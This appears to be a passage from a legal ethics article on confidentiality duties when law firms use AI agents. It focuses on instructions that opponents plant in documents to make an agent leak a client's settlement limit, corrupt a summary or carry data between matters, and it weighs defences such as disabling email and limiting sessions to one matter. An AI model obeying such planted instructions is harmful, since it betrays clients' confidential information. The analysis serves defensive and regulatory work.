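| Keep existing duties | Competence applies, but checking the summary may not reveal the omission | Reasonable efforts apply | Confidentiality applies, with some freedom to share inside an American firm |
| Add duties about incoming documents | Helps most | Helps if the firm finds the planted text | No help if nobody planted anything |
| Ban all three conditions together | No effect | Prevents it, unless an unknown channel is open | No effect |
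| Put duties on vendors | Tools could flag hidden text | Vendors could close channels that firms cannot see | Tools could limit an agent to one matter |

The ban would not prevent two of the cases, because an agent can spoil a summary, or carry a price from one file to another, without contacting anyone outside. Limiting each session to one matter would prevent most leaks between clients. The most workable reform for lawyers is probably to keep the existing duties and add both the ban and the session limit to the official comments as defaults, so that a firm that ignores them has to explain why.

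### What "reasonable" means when no defence is complete

No available defence stops every planted instruction in every setting, so a reasonable safeguard cannot mean a perfect one. In *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession*, Leben, a law professor and former appeals court judge, argues that comment 18 on Rule 1.6 has always worked this way. On his reading, the relevant questions are whether the remaining risk is acceptable and how much risk one more safeguard would remove for its cost. He points out that if lawyers had to adopt every improvement as soon as it went on sale, the minimum standard would rise whenever a vendor released a more expensive version.

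A rough calculation shows how this could apply to the defence firm. Suppose a leak would raise the settlement from $1.8 million to $2.4 million, costing the client $600,000. Suppose also that the agent would obey a planted instruction one time in five, and let p be the chance that this opponent has planted one. Then

expected loss = $600,000 × 0.2 × p

If p is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $120, and if p is one in 100, it is $1,200. Turning off the agent's email takes a few minutes, so it is reasonable at either figure. A $50,000 security system bought only for this case would pay for itself only if p were above about 40%. The ethics rules do not reduce a client's secrets to money, and nobody knows the true value of p, but the firm can still see that turning off the agent's email should come first.

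The uncertainty is a bigger problem under California's proposed definition of "reveal", which depends on whether a risk is "substantial". If p is one in 1,000, the chance of a leak in the example is one in 5,000. Lawyers could disagree about whether that risk is substantial for a secret worth $600,000.

A firm's written policies may also affect how a court judges the firm. Leben cites Johnson v. Dunn, a case about invented citations, in which the court sanctioned the individual lawyers but not their law firm, Butler Snow. The firm had AI policies, had repeatedly warned its lawyers, and required them to verify the output of its research tool, but the sanctioned lawyers had ignored these safeguards. To get similar credit after a leak, a firm would need a policy on what its agents may open and send, because a policy on citations would be irrelevant.

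### Why email and cloud storage were easier

Lawyers faced a similar worry in 1999, when the American Bar Association's ethics committee considered whether they could send client information by unencrypted email. Staff at an email provider could sometimes read messages, but federal law and the provider's own policies limited when they did. The committee also noted that commercial delivery services reserve the right to inspect packages, and nobody thought lawyers should stop using them. It concluded that email was no riskier than other accepted methods, so lawyers could use it without asking each client, but should consult the client before sending highly sensitive information.

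Ethics committees treated cloud storage in much the same way. New Hampshire's, for example, allowed it if lawyers took reasonable steps to protect client information, given its sensitivity and the cost and difficulty of the safeguards. Leben reads this history as consistently allowing lawyers to entrust client information to an outside company if law and contract restrict what the company does with it.

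That reasoning suits the risk that an AI vendor will keep client data or train on it, but not the risk of planted instructions. Email and cloud storage systems do not act on the meaning of the text they carry. If an opponent's letter asks for the client's file to be opened, an email system delivers the letter and leaves the file alone. A cloud folder can store document 4,117 next to the settlement memo for years, and nothing in the document will move the memo. The 1999 committee also worried about people whom the law or a contract could restrain, either outsiders intercepting messages or employees of the provider, whereas no contract with the vendor binds the opponent who wrote clause 14.

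Malicious email attachments are a closer comparison. They made computers act against their owners, and the profession dealt with them under the ordinary duty of care, through security software, updates and staff training. This supports the view that existing duties can adapt. But an attachment usually relies on a program flaw that the maker can repair, while a planted instruction exploits the model's ability to follow language, which is the reason people use the model.

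### Consent to a risk nobody can measure

California's guidance tells lawyers not to put confidential information into an AI tool that may present material risks to confidentiality or security, unless the client gives informed consent to the "underlying risks". Nobody can tell a client how likely an opponent is to plant an instruction, but this alone does not rule out informed consent. The Model Rules require the lawyer to adequately explain the material risks and reasonable alternatives, but not to give a probability. Patients consent to new treatments on similarly uncertain evidence.

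The alternatives are a bigger obstacle to consent for the full agent, which can read the opponent's documents and the client's file and can send email. The firm would have to tell the client that it could do nearly the same work with email turned off, and few clients would then agree to the extra risk. Consent is more useful when the choice is between an agent with no outbound channel and a review by people alone, because the client then has to weigh a small remaining risk against a real saving.

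Leben adds that clients can be hard to reach in urgent or low-value cases, where AI may help most. He recommends explaining the intended use specifically rather than including a general sentence in the engagement letter. One client also cannot consent for another. If the firm's agent can search every matter, permission from the company in the lawsuit does not cover the bidder's price.

### People whom discipline cannot reach

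Rules against invented citations have an advantage because the court will punish the same lawyer who could have prevented the mistake. A planted instruction is the work of someone other than the lawyer using the agent, often a person who has no law licence that could be taken away.

Courts have power over the parties before them. According to Bush and Gray, Judge Spader found Elliott's conduct incompatible with the good-faith certification that Connecticut requires for court filings, which applied to Elliott even without a lawyer. But a warning had not stopped Elliott, and the judge then chose the narrowest penalty that would work. That was fair for an attempt that had no effect, but it would not deter a litigant who hoped to save $600,000 by learning the other side's limit.

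A stranwho attacks the firm by email is even less likely to be punished. That person isn't already before a judge, so someone would have to trace the email before a client could sue or a prosecutor could bring charges. Tougher penalties would do little to deter attackers who expect never to be found. The rules can therefore do more by getting firms and vendors to make the attack fail than by threatening attackers.

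### What safeguards cost a small firm

Some lawyers fear that strict AI rules will favour large firms. Leben describes Morgan v. V2X, an employment case in which a Colorado federal court ordered both sides in March 2026 not to upload confidential information to consumer AI services. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, objected that the company's lawyers would still have their own tools. The judge acknowledged that her order would disadvantage people without lawyers, since the permitted services might be too expensive for them or available only to organisations.

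Colorado's task force found that small law firms may gain the most from AI because they have few staff, but may also face the greatest exposure because they often cannot afford the most secure products or check a vendor's security themselves. Cost is one of the factors in comment 18, but Leben notes that the American Bar Association omitted it when listing those factors in its 2024 opinion on generative AI. He argues that the more secure business products may be safer but not ethically required.

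A more expensive AI contract helps less against planted instructions than against some other AI risks, because much of what it adds is promises about training and storage, which do not stop this attack. One of the strongest protections is to have an AI tool with no other access summarise an opponent's documents, and a sole practitioner can do this, possibly at no extra cost. Leben describes a similar routine for medical records. The lawyer uploads only the necessary records to a separate workspace, has the tool replace names with pseudonyms, moves only the summaries into the main file, and deletes the workspace afterwards. He designed the routine to limit what a vendor holds, but it also keeps the rest of the client's file away from any instruction hidden in the records, provided the tool cannot reach other workspaces or past conversations.

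Small firms are at a disadvantage when they want an agent to do more than summarise. Often only products for larger organisations include central settings that staff cannot override, access limits for each matter and detailed logs. A sole practitioner may also have nobody to ask whether a product has an outbound channel. Colorado's task force recommends steering such lawyers towards tools with strong default protections and away from set-ups they cannot supervise.

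A clear default rule would help lawyers at small firms more than a general duty to assess risk, because they could follow it without hiring an expert. Requiring vendors to ship agents with outside messages and image loading turned off would help them further. Vendors might pass on some of the cost, but they would spread it across all their customers, whereas each small firm now has to find and change the settings itself.
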